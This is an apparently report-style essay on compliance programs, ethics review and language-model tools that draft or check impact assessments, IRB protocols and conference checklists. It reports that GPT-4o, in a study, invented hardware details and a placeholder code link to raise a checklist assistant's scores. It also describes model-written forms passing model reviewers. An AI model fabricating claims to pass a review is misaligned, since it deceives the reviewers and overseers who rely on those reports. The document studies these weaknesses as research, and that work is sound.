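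The pattern Krawiec described would also affect what programs cover. According to *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026), organizations have adopted programs almost uniformly in areas with heavy enforcement, such as bribery, money laundering and privacy, and many large firms' programs expressly tolerate some misconduct. Few laws require a company to ask whether a legal product will hurt people, so a program that follows enforcement will tend to neglect that question.

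AI companies and their customers are under pressure to move fast, which is a common reason for decoupling. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance processes*, reported a survey by the consulting firm EY in which 47 percent of AI decision-makers said they knew their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. That share is high, even though EY has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells governance advice, and a respondent could have answered yes on the basis of a single skipped approval.

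### When a check changes the question

In decoupling, people ignore a check. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, investigated whether people might instead notice a check and behave worse because of it.

In one set of experiments, participants played managers in an industry whose factories emitted toxic gas. The companies had agreed to run equipment that cleaned the emissions, but running it cost money, so each manager would do best by secretly switching it off while the others kept theirs on. Some participants faced a weak sanction (a small chance of an inspection and a small fine), and others faced none. In two studies, participants facing the weak sanction cooperated less than those facing no sanction.

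The second study suggested a reason, as participants who faced a sanction were more likely to see their choice as a business decision and less likely to see it as an ethical one. A third study led to a two-stage model. First, the presence of a sanction signals what kind of decision people are making. They then reason in the way that suits that kind of decision, so the size of the sanction matters mainly to those who already see it as a business decision.

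A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose switching off the equipment saves $20,000, and a manager who does so has a 5 percent chance of paying a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so a manager who calculates will switch the equipment off. With no fine, there is nothing to calculate, and the manager may simply ask whether he should keep his word. With a 50 percent chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected fine is $50,000, and a manager who calculates will leave the equipment on. On this model, a strong check works and so does having no check, at least among people with a conscience. A weak check works worst because it leads people to calculate when the expected fine is smaller than the savings.

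This is the closest experimental evidence that a check can displace moral thinking. But the factories and their emissions were imaginary, and what people say about the kind of decision they made may be partly a justification for it. Direct repeats by other teams are hard to find, though a well-known field experiment had a similar result. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when six of ten Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Many parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

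Much other evidence suggests that sanctions help. Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange pooled experiments on cooperation in 2011 and found that punishment considerably increased it on average. Most of those experiments used abstract games about money, in which participants may have been calculating from the start, so a fine would have displaced less moral thinking. Chui and Grieder (2019) also object to a purely economic view of sanctions. They argue that a good system should be a source of moral influence, and that researchers have paid too little attention to others involved, such as colleagues who witness wrongdoing and must decide whether to report it. Such a colleague might take a check as a sign that the company cares. The 1999 experiments therefore support a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from them, which is that a weak check can backfire, most plausibly where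 people would otherwise have felt an obligation.

Several writers on compliance think that similar effects occur in real companies. Haugh (2017) argued in *The Criminalization of Compliance* that people who commit corporate crimes need rationalizations that let them break the law and still think of themselves as good people. In his view, a company that copies the methods of criminal law also imports the features that make criminal law seem illegitimate, which makes it easier for employees to excuse themselves. Killingsworth (2012) made a related argument in *Modeling the Message*, that command-and-control messages can undermine a program's goals through what they imply about employees. In a talk summarized by City Ethics in *Institutional Corruption Conference IV*, Tenbrunsel complained that compliance systems too often concentrate on standards and neglect the purpose behind them. These writers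 propose mechanisms, but none of them shows how large the effect is in a working company.

### The Justice Department's test

Krawiec criticized authorities for rewarding appearances. The US Department of Justice now tries to look past them. When its prosecutors decide whether to charge a company or what penalty to seek, they consult the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which is built around three questions: whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice.

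Many of the questions about practice are hard to answer with a policy document. Prosecutors may ask whether the company has ever fired or disciplined anyone for the type of misconduct at issue, and whether the people who give approvals know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate a concern. They may ask whether the company tests its reporting hotline, for example by following a report from start to finish. They also ask how often the company measures its culture, and whether it asks employees how committed their managers are.

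In September 2024, the Department of Justice added questions about AI that a company uses in its compliance program, which would include many review tools. The department asks whether the company is testing the technology to see if it works as intended and fits the code of conduct, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. It also asks, "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" To answer, a company would need to know how well its human reviewers had performed. The GAO found that federal agencies lack such a measure for ethics boards, and few companies are likely to have one for a product panel.

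Attorney General Todd Blanche added to these criteria in a memo on December 3, 2026. The memo calls AI "Super Intelligence," as an executive order now requires, but Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, noted that the term's legal definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. Prosecutors are to examine what work a company delegated to AI, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks. They will also look at whether company records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did and of people's instructions, decisions and warnings. A company that arranges for its AI provider to store no prompts or outputs may have to justify that choice.

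Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that Blanche also warned that a company cannot prove its program effective just by limiting what a system can do and telling it to "follow the law." By the same reasoning, a company could not show that its review tool works by producing the prompt that tells a language model to reject unethical projects. Prosecutors may still credit a program that failed to prevent misconduct, and detecting misconduct early and reporting it to the authorities counts strongly in a company's favor. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced the memo, one of the leaders of its AI task force encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing."

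The memo creates no new legal duties, and prosecutors apply the test only once they are investigating a possible crime, so it would never cover the homework app. It also doesn't fully answer Krawiec's criticism. Software records every submission, warning and approval whether or not anyone thought about them, and an investigator could easily mistake a complete log for evidence of careful review. Test results are harder to fake than logs, because the company has to have run the tests and acted on the failures. If prosecutors press their questions about testing, companies will have less incentive to build programs for show.

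### Whether rules and values support each other

The usual reply to critics of compliance is that a company can combine compliance and integrity programs. Paine's integrity strategy includes concern for the law. In *The Influence of Ethical Control Systems*, a study of sales managers, DeConinck (2005) treats compliance and values as two parts of one control system that are "not necessarily mutually exclusive." Molina studied four American health care organizations, including the Mayo Clinic and the Veterans Health Administration, and recommends that managers balance rules and sanctions with values-based tools.

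There are good practical reasons to agree. Enforcement can make a company's values credible, because an employee who sees a colleague get away with fraud will not believe much in them. Rules also save people from rethinking settled questions, such as whether a salesperson may forge a signature. In the survey of the financial services company, employees associated both values and compliance with good outcomes, which fits this view.

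But the reply describes what well-run companies can do, and the worry is about how companies usually behave. Ethical Systems observes that companies generally pay much more attention to compliance than to ethics. It lists as open questions whether this focus crowds out ethics and whether the formal parts of a program give an organization a false sense of being ethical. The two positions are compatible, since rules and values may support each other when leaders invest in both, but rules may still weaken values in a company that invests only in rules.

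### What this predicts for an automated gate

None of these studies tested an automated gate, a software check that a project must pass before it can go ahead. The following prediction is an inference from research on fines, surveys and older compliance programs.

Unlike a fine, a failed review usually only requires a team to revise and resubmit, so there is little to fear. If the review is also easy to pass, it resembles the weak sanction in the 1999 experiments, and teams may start asking whether a project will pass instead of whether they should do it. This change should be largest in conscientious teams and smallest in teams that never asked the ethical question. Experiments on delegating tasks to machines bear on a related risk, that people feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf.

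The damage would be easy to miss. Let s be the share of seriously flawed ideas that teams fix or abandon on their own before submitting, and h the share of the rest that the review catches. The share that gets through is then (1 − s) × (1 − h). The following figures are invented and start from 100 seriously flawed ideas.

| Review | s | h | Flaws submitted | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
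| Human panel | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Automated gate, teams leave the thinking to it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70 | 21 |
| Automated gate, teams think more | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30 | 9 |

In the second row, the gate catches 70 percent of the flaws it receives and the panel catches 50 percent, but the company ends up slightly worse off with the gate. A test that sent mock projects through both reviews would favor the gate because it would measure h but not s. An annual report would also make the gate look much better, because it would show 49 flawed projects stopped, compared with the panel's 20.

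The third row is just as consistent with the research. A tool that prompted the homework team to consider who might feel hurt by its messages, while the team could still change them, could lead people to see an ethical decision in a project they would otherwise have treated as routine. Automation could also reduce the kind of decoupling that EY's survey found. Employees can skip a meeting when a deadline is close, but a gate is much harder to skip if the release system won't deploy a product without clearance, although employees can still word the product's description to get it approved.

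The row a company ends up in probably depends less on the software than on what employees see around it. The surveys suggest watching whether leaders ever delay a profitable launch over a concern that the tool did not raise, and whether the employee who raised it does well afterwards. To learn about s, a company could ask teams to record the ideas they dropped or changed before submission, and compare the numbers before and after it introduced the gate. Teams would have to trust that nobody would use the list against them.

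## The intake form: what the reviewer is told

If a harmless project and a dangerous one have the same description, a reviewer who reads only the description has to treat them alike. This applies to a committee of experts as well as to any language model.

Let v be the share of seriously flawed projects whose forms give some sign of the flaw, and let k be the share of those projects that the reviewer catches. The other flawed projects have forms that look sound, so the reviewer stops them at the same rate as sound projects, which is the false-alarm rate f. The overall detection rate is therefore h = v × k + (1 − v) × f, which gives h − f = v × (k − f).

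Suppose half of the flawed projects show their flaw on the form and f is 0.02. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the visible flaws scores 0.39, and one who catches 95 percent scores 0.47. If the company keeps the first reviewer but gets teams to reveal 70 percent of the flaws, the score rises to 0.55. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how improving the form can raise the score more than improving the reviewer. Reviewers can get around this limit by asking for more information, as two of the three boards in the GAO's undercover test did.

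### How a form loses information

Often the team does not see the risk. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, studied people who design and build AI products but are not privacy experts. One described getting "tunnel vision" about how people use a product. Another could recognize risks such as surveillance when somebody listed them, but would not have thought of them unprompted. More paperwork may not help such teams. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an abundance of templates for assessing the harms of AI, but none would work for a team that thinks, as the title puts it, that responsible AI (RAI) doesn't apply to its model.

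An ethics board may never learn that study data is used to train AI systems if its intake form has no question about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb point out that institutions use data from past studies this way, and they suspect that few if any consent forms mention it. They also argue that boards cannot in good conscience ignore the wider effects of research, which the Common Rule excludes from their review.

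Vague answers are harder to spot than blank ones. For example, "We will obtain consent" fits nearly every study and product. When the *Privy* software suggested obtaining consent, one participant objected that nobody would set out to design a product without it.

A false answer can be an outright lie, like the claim of FDA clearance that nobody checked in the GAO's test. Leaving something out is easier and probably more common. One of the *Privy* participants predicted that no developer's report would reach the leadership, because developers would not want to get in trouble for having missed a risk. How honestly people fill in the form therefore depends partly on how earlier honest answers were treated.

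Finally, a model may have written the answer. Resnik and colleagues worry most about background research on the safety of a drug, where language models can get facts and citations wrong. They cite the case of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer who died in 2001 after inhaling hexamethonium in a study at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers had not reviewed the earlier literature thoroughly. No language model was involved, but the case shows how much a board relies on searches it did not do itself. Resnik and colleagues want researchers to disclose their use of language models and take full responsibility for what they submit. Disclosure would give a board a reason to check the references, though it will become less informative as nearly everyone starts to use these tools.

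### Impact statements and checklists at AI conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tried out ethics questions on a large scale by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyzed a sample of these statements and found that they differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. They covered subjects such as bias, privacy, labor and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. The analysis shows what researchers were willing to write, but not whether the requirement changed their research. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which also studied the 2020 statements, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

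NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Under the 2026 rules, authors must complete the checklist but don't need a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2026). They should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. In the main text, however, that discussion counts toward the nine-page limit, so authors short of space have a reason to cut it. The conference can also revoke a paper's publication for violating its code of ethics.

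ICML, another large conference, lets reviewers request an ethics review. The 2026 reviewer form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional box for this, followed by a list of the expertise needed, such as privacy, discrimination or legal compliance. Because reviewers leave the box empty both when they notice no problem and when they never think about ethics, an empty box can't distinguish the two cases.

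### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could help authors with the NeurIPS checklist. The checklist had 15 questions, including whether the paper discussed negative effects on society and whether a review board had approved any research on people. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable, and added a justification. For each question, the assistant gave GPT-4 the author's answer, the conference's guidelines and the paper, and returned comments and a score, which only the authors saw.

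Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 papers. Sixty-three people answered a survey afterwards. About 70 percent of them found the assistant useful, and about the same share planned to change something. The share who found it useful was 20 points below the share who had expected to. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. One author reported that the assistant had taken a discussion of "interpretability" as a sign of research on human subjects.

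The assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and 12 or more in over half of them. Many papers may well have had gaps, but a warning that everyone gets does little to separate careful authors from careless ones. On the question about the code of ethics, the assistant came close to being a rubber stamp, because its scores varied about as much across repeated runs on the same paper as they did between different papers. This was not true of any of the other 14 questions.

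In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. In 39 of them, they had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. The score improved in 13 percent of the cases where an author had changed a justification, compared with 7 percent where the author had changed neither the answer nor the justification. Of the 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned writing better checklist justifications, the most common plan, and 6 mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing power. A justification that points to the right part of the paper helps a reader, but authors evidently put much of their effort into the form.

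Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether made-up justifications could satisfy the assistant. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the authors' justifications and the assistant's feedback, and told it to rewrite the justifications without changing the paper. After up to three rounds, average scores were higher on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o had invented a description of the hardware in one case and a placeholder web address for the code in another, and the assistant gave both full marks.

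Both fabrications were easy to expose. Anyone could have clicked on the link, and the assistant had the full paper, which did not mention the hardware. GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would probably catch more fabrications, but it would also write more convincing ones.

### Tools that suggest harms or draft the form

Other tools are used earlier, while a team is still working out what to write. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several of them. AHA! generates examples of how a system could harm different groups of people, and Farsight finds past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. Some tools write part or all of the document. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents one that drafts the risk section of a model's documentation. Others pre-fill whole impact assessments, and Meta pre-fills documents for its own product reviews.

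EthicAlly, the prototype for social scientists, flags problems that an ethics committee would probably raise, so that researchers can deal with them first. Grohmann built it in Austria, where the law requires ethics review for biomedical research but not for social science, so many researchers have neither training nor a committee. Grohmann, who heads an ethics committee, does not claim that the tool could replace one.

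Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 invented proposals, which ChatGPT had written to contain particular ethical problems. It found the intended problem in 24. It missed the problem in a plan to encourage homeless people to take jobs, which Grohmann saw as pressure to conform, though many human reviewers would have passed the plan too. In one of the 24, a surgeon wanted to interview patients on the ward he ran. The consent procedure looked proper, but the patients depended on him for their care, and EthicAlly flagged this as a fundamental conflict of interest.

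The tool could do so only because the proposal mentioned, in part of one sentence, that the interviewer was the lead consultant on the ward. A real surgeon might not have thought to mention it. The test also included no proposals written to be sound, so it cannot measure a false-alarm rate. Grohmann notes that proposals written by a model may lack the errors and complications of real ones, and plans to use human-written proposals next.

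Researchers have begun to test whether tools like these widen or narrow the range of harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health product. One group worked without help. Another first read short stories written by a model, in which such a product helped or hurt someone. A third group read the stories and also discussed them with simulated experts.

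The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured their spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. H was 2.33 without help, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. An even spread over 2^H types has entropy H, so these values correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. In the group without help, 79 percent of the answers concerned health, loss of a service or privacy. Only people who had discussed the stories mentioned political harms or violence.

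This is a large effect, but the sample was small and mostly technical. Variety is also an odd thing to maximize, because a reviewer needs the harms that matter for the product, and choosing harms at random would score close to the maximum of 4.09.

The *Privy* study came closer to measuring that. Half of its 24 participants used a version with suggestions from a language model, and half filled in a plain template. Each described three privacy risks of an invented product. Thirteen privacy experts, who did not know which version had produced which report, rated the risks on a scale from 1 to 6. Risks from the group with the model averaged 5.1 for relevance and 5.5 for severity, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 from the template group. Because everyone had to name exactly three risks, the study could not show whether the model helped anyone find more.

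The participants rated the two versions about equally useful, but the experts saw a clear difference. So the NeurIPS authors' opinions may also be a poor guide to how the checklist assistant affected their papers. Several *Privy* participants also worried about relying on the suggestions. One expected less experienced colleagues to look at them, think "sure, this looks good," and accept them.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, observed teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Teams with an AI tool listed 48 percent more impacts of the chatbot, counting benefits, risks and mitigations together. The number of risks rose by only 20 percent for the chatbot, from 80 to 96, and from 42 to 46 for the kidney system. The risks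 people thought of themselves tended to be more systemic and longer-term, while those from the tool were mostly about what the model could do or get wrong.

One participant said that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said." That is a concern for companies, where people usually fill in forms close to a deadline. Members of the chatbot teams that had the tool also felt less anxious about being responsible for the product and more comfortable recommending it. Perhaps they understood the risks better, or perhaps a long list of mitigations reassured them.

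These tools seem to widen what one team considers, especially if the members think for themselves first, as many participants preferred to do. The studies don't show what happens across a whole company. If a hundred teams take suggestions from the same model, each may list more harms than before, but they may all miss the same ones.

### One project, three forms

Consider again the homework app and its late-evening messages from a cartoon tutor. The three descriptions below are made up.

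A hurried team might write: "Reminder messages for inactive users. No new data collected. Users can opt out." All of this is true, but the reviewer learns almost nothing about the feature. The reviewer can still see that the team left out the users' ages and the timing and wording of the messages, and can ask about them.

A careful team writes that the messages go to students aged 13 to 17 at about 11 p.m., because most of them open the app then, and attaches the message texts. It adds that two of the nine students who tried the feature felt guilty about the cartoon, that the team's bonus depends on daily use, and that nobody knows how a lonely student would react. This form makes the project look worse than the first one does, but it lets the reviewer judge the feature itself and infer that somebody talked to students.

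Now the hurried team gives its three sentences to a drafting model. The draft describes "age-appropriate reminders that support continuity of learning." It lists notification fatigue, privacy and emotional pressure as risks. The safeguards it lists are a weekly limit on messages, a review of the texts by a child psychologist, and regular monitoring of students' well-being. The model has raised the central ethical issue, which the team had missed, and the tool has helped a lot if the team reads the draft and acts on it. But if the team just submits it, none of the safeguards exist, and the reviewer cannot tell from the form which happened.

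A detailed intake form used to be some evidence that a team was careful, because writing one took work. Suppose half of all teams are careful, and that 80 percent of careful teams and 20 percent of hurried ones write a detailed form. A detailed form then comes from a careful team 80 percent of the time. If drafting tools raise those shares to 95 and 85 percent, the figure falls to 53 percent, and reviewers would learn little about a team's care from the detail in its form.

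### When one model writes the form and another approves it

If the reviewer is also a language model, the review can become a closed loop in which one model writes text that makes a project look responsible and another checks whether the text does so. GPT-4o's rewriting for the NeurIPS assistant was such a loop. In the formula above, this kind of rewriting lowers v. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models judge compliance with AI regulation, warns that developers could manipulate their technical documentation in the same way to get a favorable assessment.

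Models can also overrate text written by models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded legal work that language models had written for a Polish qualifying exam. It gave uniformly higher marks than the human examiners and missed many of the weaknesses they found, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), a GPT model scored its own reports on conflict situations at 100 percent for relevance and completeness, while two human experts scored them at 62 percent.

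Most of the gap in the second result came from general leniency rather than favoritism, since the same model gave a competitor's reports 93 percent and the experts gave them 64 percent. Neither study involved ethics forms, and both used models that are now old. Newer models may be stricter, and a company can instruct its review tool to be harsh. Harsher review alone wouldn't break the loop, because the drafting model would write more.

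A long answer can also seem more thoughtful than it is. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) examined how models fill in reviewer forms, including the ethics field at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. GPT and Llama mostly gave the short standard answer that the paper needed no ethics review. Qwen restated the conference's ethics policy and explained at length why no review was necessary. The short answer may be right for most papers, and for those papers the long one only adds reading.

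To break the loop, the reviewer needs evidence that the drafting model did not write. For the homework app, the code would show whether messages have a weekly limit and what time they go out. The logs from a trial would show how many messages each student received. An invoice or an email would show whether a child psychologist ever read the texts. A human reviewer who reads only the form knows no more than the model does, so adding one is not enough. Software can do some of these checks if it has access to the code and the logs.

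Checking everything would take too long, but spot checks are fairly effective. If a form contains five invented safeguards and the reviewer checks each claim with a probability of 20 percent, the chance of exposing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With one invented safeguard, it is only 20 percent. Spot checks therefore work best against the padding that drafting models produce. AI conferences already have some of the material needed for spot checks. ICML encourages authors to submit their code and considers its availability in decisions, although the purpose is to let others reproduce the results.

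Some facts aren't in the company's files, such as whether the cartoon makes students feel guilty, which the company can learn only from students. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a way to gather many such reports by using language models to sort complaints about AI on the discussion site Reddit. This method can find harms that no team would have put on a form. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the method underrepresents older adults, women and people who don't speak English. It also works only once a product is in use, so before the launch someone at the company would have to show the messages to a few 14-year-olds and ask whether they feel guilty.

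## What language models find in ethics submissions, and what they miss

Even when a team describes its project fully, the reviewer has to notice what is wrong with it. Researchers have been testing language models on ethics documents since about 2024. The models do well at reporting what a document contains but worse at identifying what it leaves out, and nobody has a good way to score their judgments of whether a study is acceptable.

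### How a review tool works

A typical tool converts the protocol and consent form to text and splits the text into passages. For each question on its list, it searches these passages, the institution's rules and sometimes records of past decisions for relevant material. The language model receives the question with the search results and writes an answer, preferably with a quotation that a person can check. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely, but if the search misses a passage, the model answers without it. The tool then turns the answers into a list of flags, a draft report or a recommended decision.

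Ethics review questions vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a researcher wants to interview 30 farm workers in the town library about heat illness, and the labor contractor who employs them will hand out the invitations. To extract facts, a review tool has to report the number of interviews, the place and the payment, which are all in the protocol. To find omissions, it needs some idea of what a good protocol would contain, so that it can notice that this one has no plan for a worker who describes symptoms that need urgent care. To weigh values, it has to judge whether the contractor should hand out the invitations at all. Workers may be afraid to refuse their employer, but the researcher may have no other way to reach them, and no document contains the answer.

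Porsdam Mann and colleagues set out a detailed design for a review tool in *Chat-IRB?*. An institution would collect its board's past submissions, decision letters, questions to researchers and minutes, along with its policies and the relevant laws. It would then choose an existing language model. A small open model can run on the institution's own servers, which helps keep applications confidential. Engineers would train the model further, first on general material about research ethics and then on the institution's records, and connect it to a searchable store of rules and past decisions. Before launch, staff would test it, partly by comparing its conclusions with the board's earlier decisions on similar cases. After launch, they would audit it regularly and retrain it on cases where the board's final decision differed from the model's output.

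The proposed uses of a language model in ethics review range from clerical work to something close to board membership. For the clerical work, the model would check applications for missing information and suggest a review track. It would also check that the protocol sent to the board matches the consent form and the protocol the funder approved, a tedious job that software should do well. For applications that pass the first check, it would write a preliminary report with relevant precedents and a tentative comparison of risks and benefits. During a meeting, members could ask it to analyze a particular issue. It could also compare a pending decision with earlier ones and, if they conflicted, prompt members to justify the difference or reconsider.

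Porsdam Mann and colleagues called for pilot studies of this design. For now, the evidence comes from tests of simpler tools.

### Extracting facts

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a mock protocol and consent form in Japanese. The documents, which Japan's health ministry had published to train board members, described a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab. In ten runs per task, both models extracted the study design, risks and benefits correctly every time. GPT-4o got the aims and background fully right in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and the other runs were partly right. One mistake was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", which dropped the letters that mark the drug as a biosimilar, a near-copy of the original.

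The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the instructions specified which numbered sections to read for the risks and benefits. Ten runs on one protocol show only that a model gives consistent answers on that protocol, and it might do worse on another. A single evaluator graded the answers against the text. The ministry had also published mock expert reviews, but Fukataki and colleagues did not use them as an answer key because nobody had shown that the reviews were correct. There are few tests of this kind, partly because real protocols are usually too confidential to upload to a public chatbot.

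The benefits GPT-4o identified depended on its instructions. With the detailed instructions, it listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs. When the team told it only that it was a board reviewer and asked for the benefits, it listed between three and eight, including the protection of personal information, which is a safeguard, not a benefit. A board that relied on the longer list would weigh the risks against an inflated set of benefits.

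In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, British researchers tested a more clerical task. They put 32 set questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot about the participant information sheets for six clinical trials. The questions covered points such as whether a sheet explained its abbreviations, used British English and had a section on risks. None concerned whether the risks were acceptable. Two reviewers, working blind, rated 78 percent of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57 percent of ChatGPT's and 45 percent of Copilot's. Claude was also the fastest, at about seven minutes per application, and found the most departures from the official guidance. The quality of an institution's automated checks could therefore vary widely depending on which model it buys.

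The largest test comes from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which needed to know how its consent forms allow it to reuse clinical trial data. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval tool built on GPT-4.1 that answered 21 questions about each form, such as whether outside researchers may see the data. Across 438 forms, the tool matched the correct answers, supplied by the company's specialists, on 81.6 percent of questions. The team then improved the tool's instructions three times while working through another 488 forms. Accuracy rose from 84.0 percent at the start to 92.1 percent on the last 104 forms.

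Some of that gain may have come from easier documents, since each round used different forms. The specialists also decided the correct answers while looking at the tool's output, which could have influenced them. The tool processed each form in about two minutes, compared with seven for a person, but checking its answers would take up some of the five minutes saved.

An accuracy of about 90 percent per question also left most forms with at least one error. The tool answered all 21 questions correctly on 186 of the 488 forms, or 38 percent. If its errors had been spread evenly, only 10 percent of forms would have been entirely correct (0.896²¹), so the errors were concentrated in certain forms. Language was probably part of the reason. The tool got 32 of 39 Polish forms and all 10 Norwegian forms entirely right, but only 6 of 51 from South Korea and 1 of 15 from Japan.

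The tool was worst at spotting unusual restrictions on the use of data. The specialists found such restrictions in 108 of the 488 forms, and the tool caught 10 of these. It also reported a restriction in 43 of the 380 forms that had none. Its detection rate was therefore 9 percent and its false-alarm rate 11 percent, so h − f was about −0.02, and on this question the tool was a rubber stamp. Its accuracy was still 71 percent, but a tool that always answered "no restriction" would have scored 78 percent.

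These figures combine all versions of the instructions. Accuracy on the question about restrictions rose from 48 percent to 84 percent by the last round, but this doesn't show whether the tool had learned to find restrictions or had just stopped reporting them. Amugongo and colleagues noted that people also find this question hard, because restrictions have no standard wording. But a company that misses one may use patients' data in a way that the form given to patients ruled out.

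### Finding omissions

A model has to detect when a document doesn't contain the answer. To allow for this, Amugongo and colleagues had their tool answer most questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", using "not applicable" when a form did not mention the subject. The table shows how often the tool was right on four of these questions.

| May the company share the data... | Form allows it | Form doesn't mention it | Form forbids it |
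|---|---|---|---|
| with research partners? | 351 of 382 (92%) | 93 of 104 (89%) | 2 of 2 |
| with sponsors, affiliates or processors? | 409 of 418 (98%) | 25 of 67 (37%) | 3 of 3 |
| to study drugs related to the trial drug? | 295 of 307 (96%) | 103 of 177 (58%) | 4 of 4 |
| to study any drug? | 272 of 282 (96%) | 88 of 192 (46%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The tool rarely went wrong when a form gave permission. Nearly half of all its wrong answers came from forms that didn't address the question, where it inferred a yes or a no. Each time, it quoted a real passage from the form, but the passage didn't support the answer. This error is hard for a busy reviewer to catch, since a quotation looks like proof and checking it properly means reading the text around it.

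Other tests used short descriptions of problem studies. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) gave four language models seven validated case studies and asked who could take part, who was vulnerable, what the consent form should disclose, whether the risks were reasonable and whether a placebo was justified. Every model identified several issues in each case, but the models also missed important ones, and the researchers recommended them only as an aid to human review. A later study in the *Journal of Empirical Research on Human Research Ethics* tested three AI platforms on ten cases. According to the American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, the platforms effectively identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable groups, breaches of good clinical practice and gaps in a board's procedures. The investigators still wanted people to validate the output.

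Case studies are an easier test than real applications because they are usually written around an ethical problem, and their questions point to where it might be. Like Grohmann's test of EthicAlly, tests based on case studies therefore provide little evidence of how often a tool would object to a sound project.

Checking a document against a list of required statements is the simplest way to find omissions, but people can mistake it for a judgment about ethics. *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026) describes a system that writes ethics applications for studies of hospital data. Experts corrected its drafts over three or four rounds, and a language model then scored the final documents, partly on six items under "ethical adequacy". Two of the three documents scored 83 percent, losing marks for missing statements on conflicts of interest and regulatory compliance.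 Adding a sentence to each would have raised its score without changing the study.

### Weighing values

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, came closer to testing judgment. It used a real proposal to collect and analyze YouTube and TikTok videos in which young girls promote beauty products. The proposal came from a research group that one of the three led. Two trained ethicists and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewed it independently, following much the same instructions. Each model was run five times.

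One ethicist listed five issues and the other ten, with only three in common: bias in the data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. The first also asked whether the methods could answer the research question and whether the study counted as research on human subjects. The second raised seven more, including harm to the research team, the platforms' terms of service and the energy that AI models use. Hey and colleagues concluded that language models can already give researchers valuable support. They also warned against judging a review by the number of issues it lists, because a good review of a sound study might list none, and wrote that no fully objective standard exists for a high-quality ethics review.

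It is therefore unclear what a good score would be. A model that matched the first ethicist would have missed most of the issues the second one raised. Listing every issue either of them raised would look thorough, but somebody would still have to decide whether the children's privacy matters more than the electricity.

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) put newer models through a comparable test outside ethics. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 160 research abstracts for an event at a children's hospital, and the study compared their scores with those of 14 senior researchers. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the three models ranged from 0.59 to 0.87, depending on the criterion. Claude and ChatGPT agreed moderately well with the researchers on clarity and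 results, with scores between 0.54 and 0.62. On the importance of the work, agreement with the researchers was only 0.31 for Claude, 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for Gemini.

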